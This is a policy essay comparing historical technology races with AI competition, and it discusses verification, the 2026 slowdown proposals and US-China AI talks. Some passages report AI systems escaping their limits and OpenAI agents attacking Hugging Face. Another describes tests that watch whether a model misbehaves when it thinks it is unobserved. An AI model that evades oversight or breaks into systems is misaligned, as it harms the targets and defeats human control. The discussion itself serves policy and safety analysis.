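In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and within weeks it launched the first satellite. In February 1959 its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that mass production of ICBMs had begun. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a secret CIA history released in 2011, describes how in June 1959 the agency's analysts accepted the claim as fact. Nobody had yet identified an operational launch site.

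The forecast that followed, in the United States Intelligence Board's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, was far too high. Parkinson and Potter compare it with later counts of actual Soviet launchers.

| Date | Actual launchers | Main forecast | Main forecast as a multiple of the actual number | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | About 9 | 35 |
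| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 35 to 50 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | About 7 to 9 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | About 4 to 5 | 640 |

The board was right that the Soviets had no crash programme. Its main mistake was to infer from their continued testing that they would deploy their first ICBM widely. The missile was huge and could not hold its fuel for long, so Soviet leaders built only a few and waited for a smaller one.

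The forecasts also matched the interests of the agencies that made them. In August 1960 the Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles of its own, expected 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963. The CIA's director favoured a figure of 400, and the Army and Navy 200. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, calculated that a large programme might need as many as 500,000 construction workers, yet the agency saw no trace of them. The Air Force replied that American intelligence was missing the evidence, an argument under which no failure to find evidence could count against a missile gap.

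Satellite photographs and a spy ended the argument over the missile gap. An American satellite returned its first usable film of the Soviet Union in August 1960, and in the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel, told his British and American contacts that the gap was a hoax. That September, the Director of Central Intelligence's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) cut the estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force still estimated about 50.

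The Bulletin repeats the recollection of Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear adviser, that the 1961 estimate counted exactly four Soviet ICBMs. The declassified text does not support that figure, which comes from later analysis. The later analysis does support his larger point that the United States was about ten to one ahead.

The American build-up continued after the missile gap had vanished. John Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In October 1961 his administration announced that America was well ahead, yet the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1962 Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for Soviet weakness in ICBMs. Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war in that crisis at between one in three and even, as AI Frontiers notes.

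Scholars dispute whether American racing caused the later Soviet build-up. The *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963) found no sign that the Soviets were trying to match American numbers of intercontinental weapons, but by about 1970 they had more ICBMs than the United States. This fits the idea that the United States provoked the build-up. However, *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?* (Trachtenberg, 2020) cites the strategist Albert Wohlstetter's research from the 1970s, which rejected the view that the United States was the main instigator. The 1961 estimate also judged that Soviet leaders already wanted several hundred launchers. American analysts overestimated the Soviet force in 1959 and then underestimated its growth.

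Satellites settled the missile gap debate by photographing launchers, but their images cannot show what an AI model is able to do. The AI researcher Missy Cummings, cited in the Bulletin, warns that AI advances are fairly easy to fake. A boast like Khrushchev's might therefore take longer to disprove today.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with an atomic bomb from July 1945 until the Soviet test of 29 August 1949, a little over 49 months. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime science, had expected a capable rival to catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, thought it might take 20.

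Intelligence analysts started with a reasonable forecast of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb, then made it worse. In October 1946, they expected one between 1950 and 1953, according to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005). The July 1948 *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* gave mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible one. Analysts repeated this estimate five days before the first Soviet test.

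US intelligence analysts repeated their forecast of a Soviet bomb in mid-1953 even after the Soviet Union had tested one. On 9 September 1949 the director of central intelligence told President Harry Truman of unusual radioactivity over the Pacific and suggested an atomic explosion in Asia, according to Burr (2019). The National Security Archive notes that the director's analysts issued another paper with the mid-1953 forecast three days before Truman announced the Soviet bomb.

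The forecasts depended on the belief that a policy of denial had left Moscow short of uranium. Britain and the United States had bought up high-grade ore abroad and restricted exports of related equipment. A factory at Bitterfeld in East Germany, however, was sending the Soviets 30 tons of pure calcium a month, while the whole United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium of that purity was used only to make uranium metal, so the shipments implied a programme far larger than the ore estimates allowed. A spy at the factory reported the shipments, but the analysts trusted prewar geological surveys over his reports and kept their estimates.

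The dates suggest that American experience was a reasonable guide to Soviet progress, though Steury also thinks it was a poor one. In June 1947 analysts judged that the Soviets had at most a small experimental reactor. The United States had gone from such a reactor to a bomb in 31 months, which made January 1950 the earliest date for a Soviet bomb. The first Soviet reactor had in fact started in December 1946, and the bomb followed 32 months later. The analysts misjudged the starting point by about six months, and their belief in an ore shortage added more than three years to their estimate.

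Espionage shortened the American nuclear monopoly. Klaus Fuchs and other spies at Los Alamos gave Moscow the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the spies' help. By his estimate, perfect secrecy would have extended the monopoly from four years to six or seven.

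**The Baruch Plan.** While the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, it tried to put atomic energy under international control. In June 1946 its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous part of the industry, starting with the uranium mines. No state would be able to veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only when the system was working.

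Soviet diplomats wanted the opposite order, with a ban and the destruction of existing bombs before any controls, and they insisted on keeping the veto. The UN commission approved the American plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never carried out because it needed Soviet consent.

Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, so he might have refused any plan. But Baruch's terms also gave him a reason to refuse, because Soviet scientists would have had to stop work while the Americans kept their bombs and the knowledge of how to make more. If a country leading in AI proposed to freeze development, its rivals would have the same reason to be suspicious.

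**Preventive war.** Some Americans, including the mathematician John von Neumann, wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build a nuclear arsenal. In September 1950 the Air Force suspended the head of its Air War College for publicly advocating preventive war, and Truman rejected the idea that same month.

Morality and public opinion counted against an attack, as did doubts that it would succeed. The United States had only about 13 atomic bombs in 1947. In May 1949 the Harmon report, a military review, estimated that the planned atomic offensive would destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industrial capacity but would not force a surrender by itself. The monopoly also fell far short of giving the United States control. It may have discouraged a Soviet attack on Western Europe, but it did not stop communists from seizing power in Czechoslovakia in 1948 or Stalin from blockading Berlin.

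**The hydrogen bomb.** The Soviet test prompted Washington to seek another lead. In October 1949 a scientific committee under Robert Oppenheimer advised against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than an atomic bomb. Truman overruled the committee in January 1950, largely because he believed the Soviets could build one too.

Soviet scientists had begun serious work on a hydrogen bomb by 1948. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design it, later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. His account is some of the best evidence for the rivalry premise in the five cases, because he worked inside the rival's programme.

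The new lead was also shorter. The Soviets tested a thermonuclear weapon in August 1953, nine months after the first American test, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. Nine months understates the American lead, because the Soviet device used a more limited design. The Soviets tested a true equivalent in November 1955, three years after the Americans.

An advocate of AI dominance can fairly reply that 13 bombs were too few to give decisive power, whereas a developer can copy an AI system as many times as its chips allow. An AI breakthrough would also be harder to detect, because it would leave no airborne trace like the fallout that revealed the Soviet test within days.

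### Computers for the Soviet bloc

From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), based in Paris, to agree on which technologies to keep from communist countries. Computers became one of its main concerns because armed forces needed them to design weapons and guide missiles.

Western leaders assumed that denying the Soviet Union technology would preserve their military advantage, and the gap in computing did stay wide. The Soviet Union had built good early computers of its own, but in the late 1960s its leaders chose to copy IBM's System/360, announced in 1964. The first Soviet versions appeared in about 1972, when IBM was already selling the next generation. By the late 1980s Americans had tens of millions of personal computers, while the Soviet Union had perhaps a few hundred thousand.

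Soviet agents worked hard to get round the controls. In 1981 and 1982 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer, gave French intelligence thousands of documents about a large programme to steal Western technology. In 1983 Swedish and West German customs officers seized powerful American computers on their way to the Soviet Union. The effort suggests that the controls were an obstacle, since the Soviet Union would have had little reason to smuggle technology it could easily buy or make.

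It is much harder to say how much of the Soviet lag they caused. Soviet factories had trouble making reliable components, planners gave managers little reason to adopt new machines, and secrecy kept researchers apart. Copying IBM also tied the industry to designs that were already old.

Cars are a useful comparison because the West was willing to sell the Soviet Union the technology. Fiat helped it build a huge, modern car factory that opened in 1970. The factory and its successor company kept making versions of its first model until 2012. If Soviet carmakers fell behind even with legal access to Western methods, Soviet computer makers would probably have fallen behind without CoCom's export controls, though perhaps not as far.

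The controls lasted because few countries outside the alliance could supply advanced computers, but the allies did not always agree. In 1957 Britain dropped a stricter set of controls on China because it wanted the trade. Today's chip controls similarly depend on allies. But China is a far stronger opponent than the Soviet Union was. Its companies make much of the world's electronics, compete fiercely at home and sell abroad, so controls alone are unlikely to leave it as far behind as the Soviet Union was.

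### Satellites

American policymakers assumed in the late 1990s that they could withhold satellite technology without losing the market. American companies had helped investigate failed Chinese rocket launches, and Congress feared they had passed on knowledge useful for missiles. One of the companies, Space Systems/Loral, later paid a $14 million fine, according to Milbank's *ITAR Reform*.

Congress responded with a law that, from 1999, treated all satellites and their parts as weapons. They became the only items on the munitions list that the president could not adjust, as the White House later complained.

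American companies then lost a large part of the market, though the estimates disagree about how much.

| Source of the figures | Earlier American share | Later American share | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A study that CSIS describes | 63% (1996–98) | 41% (2002–05) | 35% |
| The Space Review | 83% (before 1999) | 50% (after 1999) | 40% |
| Industry association, as Issue Number One reports | 75% (1995) | 25% (2005) | 67% |

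The association's figures need the most caution because it represented companies that wanted looser rules. In SpaceWar's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components* (2012), it put the lost revenue at $21 billion from 1999 to 2009, or about $2 billion a year. Issue Number One gives almost the same sum for each year, which is probably a mistake.

Sources disagree about the cause. The Congressional Research Service's *The Commercial Space Industry and Launch Market* says the law encouraged foreign rivals to expand at American expense. The Space Review considers the rules a significant cause but not the only one. European manufacturers were improving anyway, and the market is so small that a few large orders can change market shares substantially.

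The behaviour of Chinese customers is the best evidence that the controls mattered. According to The Space Review, Chinese operators bought no satellites subject to the American rules after the change and turned to European suppliers instead. FlightGlobal reported that foreign manufacturers also began to advertise satellites as "ITAR-free", meaning free of parts covered by the American arms regulations. This suggests that buyers cared whether the rules applied.

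The law may still have kept some missile knowledge from China, which was its purpose. But Congress was slow to correct the commercial damage. In April 2012 the Defense and State departments recommended moving many satellites to the Commerce Department's more flexible list, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Report on Satellite Export Control Policy Reform*. The president regained his authority in January 2013, more than 14 years after Congress removed it.

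Satellite buyers could turn to established European companies. Buyers of the most advanced AI chips have fewer alternatives, so controls on those chips should stay effective for longer. The satellite case is a better guide to AI models than to chips, because customers can already switch to Chinese models.

### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile. His advisers thought that a nuclear power gained little from such weapons and that American research might show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. In 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed an international treaty banning biological weapons.

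The treaty had no inspections. A state that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. American leaders accepted this partly because they thought the weapons had so little military value that cheating would not be very dangerous.

Soviet leaders expanded their programme almost at once. They set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories, and at its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Moscow blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned the full scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992, 20 years after the treaty, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

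Soviet cheating is one of the best examples an advocate of racing could cite of a rival exploiting American restraint. But two decades of it gave the Soviet Union no decisive advantage, and the United States lost little by keeping its word, because its nuclear forces still deterred an attack. The outcome might have been much worse with a weapon that could defeat those forces.

Soviet leaders may also have doubted that the Americans had stopped. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former diplomat, argued that American double agents had fed Moscow false reports of a continuing secret programme. If so, the United States helped to weaken the effect of its own restraint. Historians also point to Soviet scientists who promised their leaders new weapons from genetic engineering. There is no good way to separate the two causes.

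A biological weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine factory. Inspectors would find a large data centre easier to recognise, but they would struggle to detect improvements in algorithms, which a small team can make in an ordinary office.

### What the cases mean for the premises

| Case | What leaders assumed | Main evidence at the time | How long the lead lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
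| German bomb | Germany might be ahead | American progress | From 1942 to the end of the war | Germany's defeat ended the contest |
| Missile gap | The Soviets would soon be far ahead | Missile tests and boasts | The US led until the late 1960s | Soviet build-up |
| Nuclear monopoly | Lack of ore would delay a Soviet bomb | Prewar geological surveys | 49 months | Soviet programme, with help from spies |
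| Soviet computers | Denial would keep the Soviets behind | Soviet demand for Western machines | About 40 years | The Soviet Union collapsed first |
| Satellites | Buyers would stay with American suppliers | High market share | Much of it went within about six years | European competition |
| Biological weapons | Cheating would bring little advantage | Thin intelligence on Soviet work | No lead; the cheating lasted about 20 years | Defectors and the Soviet collapse |

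These cases weaken the decisive power premise more than the other premises. For four years only the United States had the atomic bomb, then the most powerful weapon in history. That was six to 12 times as long as its present lead in AI, yet the United States could not make the Soviet Union accept international control. The bomb helped to end the war with Japan, but Japan was already losing and had no atomic bomb of its own.

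Earlier races give the protection premise mixed support. Controls on machines worked better than controls on knowledge. CoCom slowed the flow of computers to the Soviet bloc for decades, but the bloc had a weak civilian industry and few other places to buy them. Spies took the atomic bomb's design within months, and buyers of restricted satellites found other suppliers within a few years.

Whether rivals were racing varied by country and period. Germany was not racing to build an atomic bomb in 1943, and the Soviet Union had hardly begun to deploy ICBMs in 1960. But Soviet leaders did race for the atomic and hydrogen bombs, and they cheated on the biological weapons ban. So a government cannot infer a rival's intentions from its ideology or from its behavior on a single technology. Analysts also misjudged Soviet capabilities, overestimating the country's missiles and underestimating its atomic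 research.

The lead narrowed in nuclear weapons and widened in computers, so these cases do not support the claim that leads generally grow. None of them involved a technology that could improve itself, so they are a poor test of an intelligence explosion. They offer weak support for the premise that rivals will not interfere with the leader. Stalin did not attack the American bomb programme, but he had no means of reaching it and was learning a great deal about it from his spies.

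Earlier technology races are least useful for understanding how to control AI systems, because a bomb has no goals of its own. But the Manhattan Project does suggest that secrecy weakens control by institutions. Only a few members of Congress knew about the project. Truman learned what it was building only when he became president in April 1945, and he approved the bomb's use within four months.

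### Invention and spread

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studies how technology has changed the balance of economic power over longer periods. He argues that a country gains the greater advantage by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy, even if others invented much of it. The usual explanation is that a country rises by dominating a new industry early and collecting most of the profits.

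Ding tests this on three industrial revolutions. France had excellent scientists, but Britain moved ahead in the first because its many mechanics and engineers could use new machinery across different trades. Before the First World War, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economic power by spreading machine tools and standardised manufacturing more widely. In the 1980s Japan dominated memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It did not, largely, Ding argues, because computing spread faster through American industry.

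A few brilliant researchers can make a breakthrough, but a country needs a very large number of competent engineers to adapt it to every factory and office. The Soviet Union fits this pattern, since it could build capable computers but put few of them to use.

If AI follows the same pattern, an eight-month lead in frontier models will matter less than how quickly companies and public services learn to use them. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief applies similar reasoning to defence. It notes that the American military can take more than a year to certify a model, which is longer than the country's lead. A rival with a slightly worse model could put it into service first.

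Ding's finding concerns economic leadership over decades, so it is stronger evidence against a strategy that neglects adoption than against the possibility of a sudden military advantage. AI could also weaken the pattern Ding found by doing the engineering that adoption requires. The developer of the best systems might then also be the fastest to use them.

### How far five cases can go

These cases are a selective sample, because writers on AI tend to cite races that turned out to be mistakes or ended badly, and historians have studied them closely for the same reason. A strategist who wanted to defend dominance could cite the First Opium War of 1839 to 1842, in which Britain used steamships and guns to defeat a much larger Chinese empire and force it to open ports and give up Hong Kong. China had no nuclear weapons to deter Britain, but the case does show that a technological lead can be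 decisive.

The five cases also overlap. The Soviet Union is the rival in most of them, and the United States is always the leader or one of the leaders. If Soviet secrecy or American politics explains the results, the cases amount to fewer than five separate tests.

Even five independent cases would be weak evidence about how often a technological lead brings decisive power. If the true rate were 45%, five randomly chosen leads would still all fail to bring it about one time in 20 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). So the record cannot rule out a substantial chance that the next lead will be decisive.

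These cases are most useful for disproving claims that something always happens. One failed monopoly shows that sole possession of a powerful technology does not guarantee control, and Biopreparat shows that a rival will not always match American restraint. To draw more exact conclusions about AI, a government needs current evidence about the rival and analysts whose budgets do not depend on what they find.

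## What governments should do when a premise fails

A government need not abandon its whole dominance strategy when one premise fails, but it has to know which premise failed. It should negotiate if a rival has caught up, but if its own AI systems are escaping control, it should stop first and then negotiate.

### A response for each premise

| Premise | Failure | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | A rival draws level | Seek an agreement, because a pause by one side would now put it behind |
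| Protection | Rivals copy each new system within months | Prepare defences against AI that others will soon have, and rely less on secrecy |
| Widening | AI does most research but the gap stays the same | Plan for a long contest, with steady spending on research, energy and skilled workers |
| Decisive power | A wide lead gives no control over a nuclear-armed rival | Put adoption and resilience ahead of being first |
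| Non-interference | A rival prepares to sabotage or attack AI projects | Open lines of communication and state clear limits before doing anything else |
| Control | AI systems escape their limits, or a few people could use them to seize power | Stop, then verify that other developers have stopped too |
| Rivalry | The rival is not trying to build superintelligence | Slow down, and keep checking what the rival is doing |

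The United States can pause alone and stay ahead only if the pause is shorter than its lead. If it were level with China, even a short pause would put it behind, so it would need China to pause as well. An agreement might also be easier to reach then, because neither country would have to accept second place. The Baruch Plan, by contrast, would have preserved an American advantage.

Restraint would give up less of the American lead if China is not racing. Suppose China is six months behind and advances at half the American speed because it uses most of its chips to serve customers. After a six-month American pause, the United States would still be ahead by three months' worth of progress. If China were advancing at full speed, the lead would be gone.

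A government that gives up on decisive power still has much to compete for. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, an article from July 2025, describes the sprint for AGI as only one of five contests with China. The others include using AI in national security and in the economy, and shaping the world market for the technology. The article considers the American position in those contests far more precarious than the narrow lead in the sprint for AGI. If AGI brings no decisive advantage, the other contests matter more, and money that would have gone into reaching AGI a few months sooner would be better spent on them.

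Some responses conflict. If the United States lost its lead in the same month that its best system escaped control, the lost lead would be a reason not to pause alone, but the escape would be a reason to stop at once. It should stop, because a system that nobody can direct gives it no usable advantage over China. Having already stopped, it would be in a weak position to bargain for China to do the same. It would be much better off if the two countries had worked out the terms of a joint pause beforehand.

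### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, a law student who used to build AI systems for the government, think most confident advice about AI rests on hidden assumptions. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, they ask three questions. Will AI reach superintelligence, or will progress be uneven and stop at some limit, at least for a while? Can rivals easily copy a breakthrough? Is China racing to the frontier? Each question has two possible answers, so the combinations describe eight possible worlds.

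| World | AI progress | Copying | China | Main advice for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Consider a new Manhattan Project, with the tightest enforceable export controls |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Keep the frontier secure, set a safe pace and earn other countries' trust |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Race defensively and prepare the country for AI-enabled attacks |
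| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to strengthen defences, and invest in robotics |
| Five | Limited | Hard | Racing | Fund research for the long term and spread AI through industry and the military |
| Six | Limited | Hard | Not racing | Concentrate on safety, medicine, education and shared prosperity |
| Seven | Limited | Easy | Racing | Make exports of American AI a central part of foreign policy |
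| Eight | Limited | Easy | Not racing | Make trusted American and allied systems the world's default |

Some investments help in nearly all of these worlds. Sullivan and Feldman list chips and data centres, energy, basic research, skilled people, advanced manufacturing and close work with allies. They also want risk management in every world, mainly to prevent a loss of control over superintelligence in World One and the misuse of AI for biological or cyber attacks in World Five.

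Other policies help in only one or two worlds and may do harm elsewhere. The essay proposes a new Manhattan Project only for World One. In World Three, a single national champion would add little security because rivals would quickly copy whatever it built. Open-sourcing safe versions of important systems makes the most sense in World Seven, where secrecy achieves little, but in World One it could give away the lead.

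The value of export controls depends on why copying is easy. If China has built its own supply of advanced chips, the controls are nearly useless. If it relies on theft or distillation, they can still slow it down. Sullivan and Feldman warn that in World Seven the controls might, in extreme cases, even hurt American efforts to sell AI abroad.

They advise officials to choose the world they think most likely, test each policy against it, and then check what the policy would do in the most dangerous worlds. Assigning probabilities makes this easier. Suppose officials put the chance of superintelligence at 30%, the chance that copying is hard at 40% and the chance that China is racing at 30%. If the three are independent, World One has a probability of 3.6% and World Eight 29%. A government should still prepare for a world with a 3.6% chance if the stakes are high enough, but without building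 its whole policy around it.

However, the three are unlikely to be independent. Sullivan and Feldman expect that China would start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence. If China's chance of racing rises to 80% when superintelligence is possible, the probability of World One rises from 3.6% to 9.6%. A policy suited to a China that isn't racing may therefore be out of date when it matters most, after the United States reaches superintelligence.

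The evidence from 2026 fits World Four or World Eight best. Chinese developers match American models within about four to eight months, and Beijing has put adoption ahead of a sprint to AGI. It is still unclear whether superintelligence is close. The essay recommends competing to spread American systems abroad in both worlds, and does not recommend a crash programme in either.

The framework leaves out some of the premises. It has no axis for sabotage or for whether the United States is ahead, and it treats control as a matter of good management. Sullivan and Feldman suggest that if superintelligence came within reach, a question could be added about whether it would be beneficial or dangerous. By then it may be late to start planning for danger. But adding questions quickly becomes impractical, since a yes or no for each of the seven premises gives 128 worlds. Sullivan and Feldman want a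 plan ready for each of their eight worlds, and few governments could keep even eight plans up to date.

### Turning a national project towards a halt

If a US national project discovers that its strategy is too dangerous, Barnett and Scher want it to turn into an effort to stop frontier AI development worldwide. They mostly list research questions that a government would have to settle beforehand, and don't offer a finished plan.

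Barnett and Scher suggest that the project could find out by testing for dangerous abilities, forecasting when those abilities will arrive, and staging opportunities for a model to misbehave when it seems that nobody is watching. They also suggest looking at easier versions of the problem, such as stopping users from tricking models into breaking their rules. Developers have long tried to do this, and if they cannot, they will probably also fail to give a far more capable system reliable goals. This sign is useful because it is available years before superintelligence, though a developer could fail at the easier task simply by not making it a priority.

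Barnett and Scher ask who should detect danger, who should have the authority to change course, and what would make those people willing to use it. By changing course, the leaders of a national project would be giving up the most powerful position in the country, perhaps in the world.

Part of a national project would be useful in a halt. If the government had already gathered frontier development into a few secure sites, only those sites would need to stop. The project's staff would know which experiments are dangerous, and its security would keep finished models from leaking. But a project built to beat China would have given China good reason to distrust it. To persuade China to stop too, the United States might need what Barnett and Scher call a "verification megaproject".

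An agreement to continue developing AI safely would probably be harder to write than an agreement to stop. It would have to ban misaligned AI while allowing other progress, and researchers have no reliable way to tell whether an AI is misaligned. It is much easier for an inspector to check whether a data centre is training a large model than whether that model has acceptable goals.

The two researchers who prefer a halt acknowledge that it would be difficult to put in place, would delay the benefits of AI and might have to last decades. They rate the risk of war and loss of control as low under a halt and high under a national project. These ratings are their own judgement, they already favoured a halt, and they assume that it works. A halt that one side secretly broke could be more dangerous than open competition.

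### What verification has to do

Barnett and Scher use the term "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development on demand. They want governments to build it before agreeing whether to use it. They argue it would be valuable even to people who do not fear misaligned AI, because its monitoring would also help against terrorism and other threats.

Verification would start with the chips, because they are easier to track than ideas. In "What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?" (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that each advanced chip occasionally save a copy of part of the model it was training. The developer would keep records of its training runs, and inspectors would take chips at random and check that the saved copies matched the records.

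Random checks can work without covering every chip. If a country uses 1% of its declared chips for a forbidden project, inspectors who examine 300 chosen at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one misused chip (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If it uses only 0.1%, they need to examine about 3,000 for the same chance.

The calculation works only for chips that inspectors know about. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling leaves China's stock of foreign chips uncertain by more than a million H100-equivalents. A hidden data centre with a small fraction of that number could still support a serious project. An agreement would therefore need an initial count that both sides believed. China would have to reveal chips it was not supposed to have, and Washington might have to promise not to punish anyone for them.

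Verification also gets harder over time. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 after two years and about 400 after five. A limit on large data centres would then miss most of the danger. A halt that also stopped research on algorithms would slow this decline, but inspectors would struggle to enforce it. Barnett and Scher ask how far AI capabilities can spread before an Off Switch stops being feasible.

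There is no agreed estimate of how long such a system would take to build, and past arms control treaties suggest a wide range. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles in December 1987, and inspections began the following July. That was fast, but both sides had spent decades counting each other's missiles from space. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty called for 337 monitoring stations and laboratories. Almost 30 years later, about nine-tenths of them were ready, and politics had caused much of the delay.

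When governments need to start work on verification depends on how long it takes to build. If it takes three years and signposts give nine months' warning that control is failing, the work has to start 27 months before the warning. Governments that waited for proof that a halt was necessary would have no way to verify compliance when the halt began.

A government can do much of this work without a treaty. It can register its own advanced chips, make companies report serious incidents, train inspectors and test monitoring devices in American data centres. These steps would also help it make its own companies comply with a shared duty to pause. Only letting foreign inspectors in requires the rival's agreement.

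### The slowdown proposals of 2026

AI company staff published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in July 2026, and their employers took up the idea in September. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, he called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

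Any of these companies could have slowed down alone, but Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, say that competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from Trump held them back. The companies' proposals therefore depended on joint action and, to some extent, on regulation.

Amodei published a second part on 30 November, with principles for a federal law. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted Axios article, reports that the law would let the government block training or releases and would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that companies would have to assess risks before each training run, before using a model internally and before selling it.

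The waiting period slows the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion by delaying the use of each model to build its successor. Suppose a company produces a new generation every six months and the wait adds two to three months each time. Each generation would then take eight to nine months, which would slow progress by a quarter to a third. If a Chinese rival one generation behind kept producing a new generation every six months, it would catch up in 18 to 24 months. In practice it might take longer, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and would have fewer new ones to copy.

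On the same day, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, instead proposed shared limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each limit. This idea addresses the control premise more directly than a fixed delay does, but regulators would need to measure how much smarter than people a system is, which existing tests do poorly.

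Anthropic has already slowed down a little, postponing the main training of its next flagship model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to UA.News, Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay and the company might extend it. Dozens of engineers moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were to follow.

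This is better evidence of voluntary restraint than the pauses of the summer, which came after systems had escaped. It is still limited, because six weeks is only about a quarter of a six-month national lead, and Anthropic kept its smaller research projects going, which will make up for some of the lost time. The company had also raised $81.3 billion in a stock market listing 11 days before it published the essay, so it could afford a short delay more easily than most companies.

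David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that help the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of audits but businesses with many small custom models cannot. A law could avoid much of this problem by covering only models above a certain level of compute or capability. But Ya Libnan notes that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and modify, and such a law would not cover those.

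By early December Congress had passed none of this, but the voluntary White House accord now had dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the administration said the companies had agreed to form internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and board committees would aim to meet by then to review compliance. If the companies keep to these dates, the government will have better information about failures of control, but it still won't have a rule that requires anyone to stop.

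### The dialogue with China

Trump and Xi agreed in September to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The two sides planned another exchange for November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one uses "AI". The Greek technology site InfoCom pointed out that the announcement did not include a starting date for the channel or define which incidents would justify using it and what information each side would share.

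For an AI incident channel between the US and China to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, says Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably employ technical staff for the purpose. Triolo expects one trigger for notification to be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

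Nine days passed before OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, which shows why reporting at home comes first. If the agents had broken into a Chinese company, Washington could have known that something was wrong and still had nothing useful to tell Beijing for more than a week. By then, Chinese officials might have concluded that the United States had attacked them.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a slightly broader agenda on 10 November, saying he expected the US and China to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

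Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement appeared in no written statement. Neither government has said how it would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two governments would have to decide which operations count as major, and whether an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds counts as involved.

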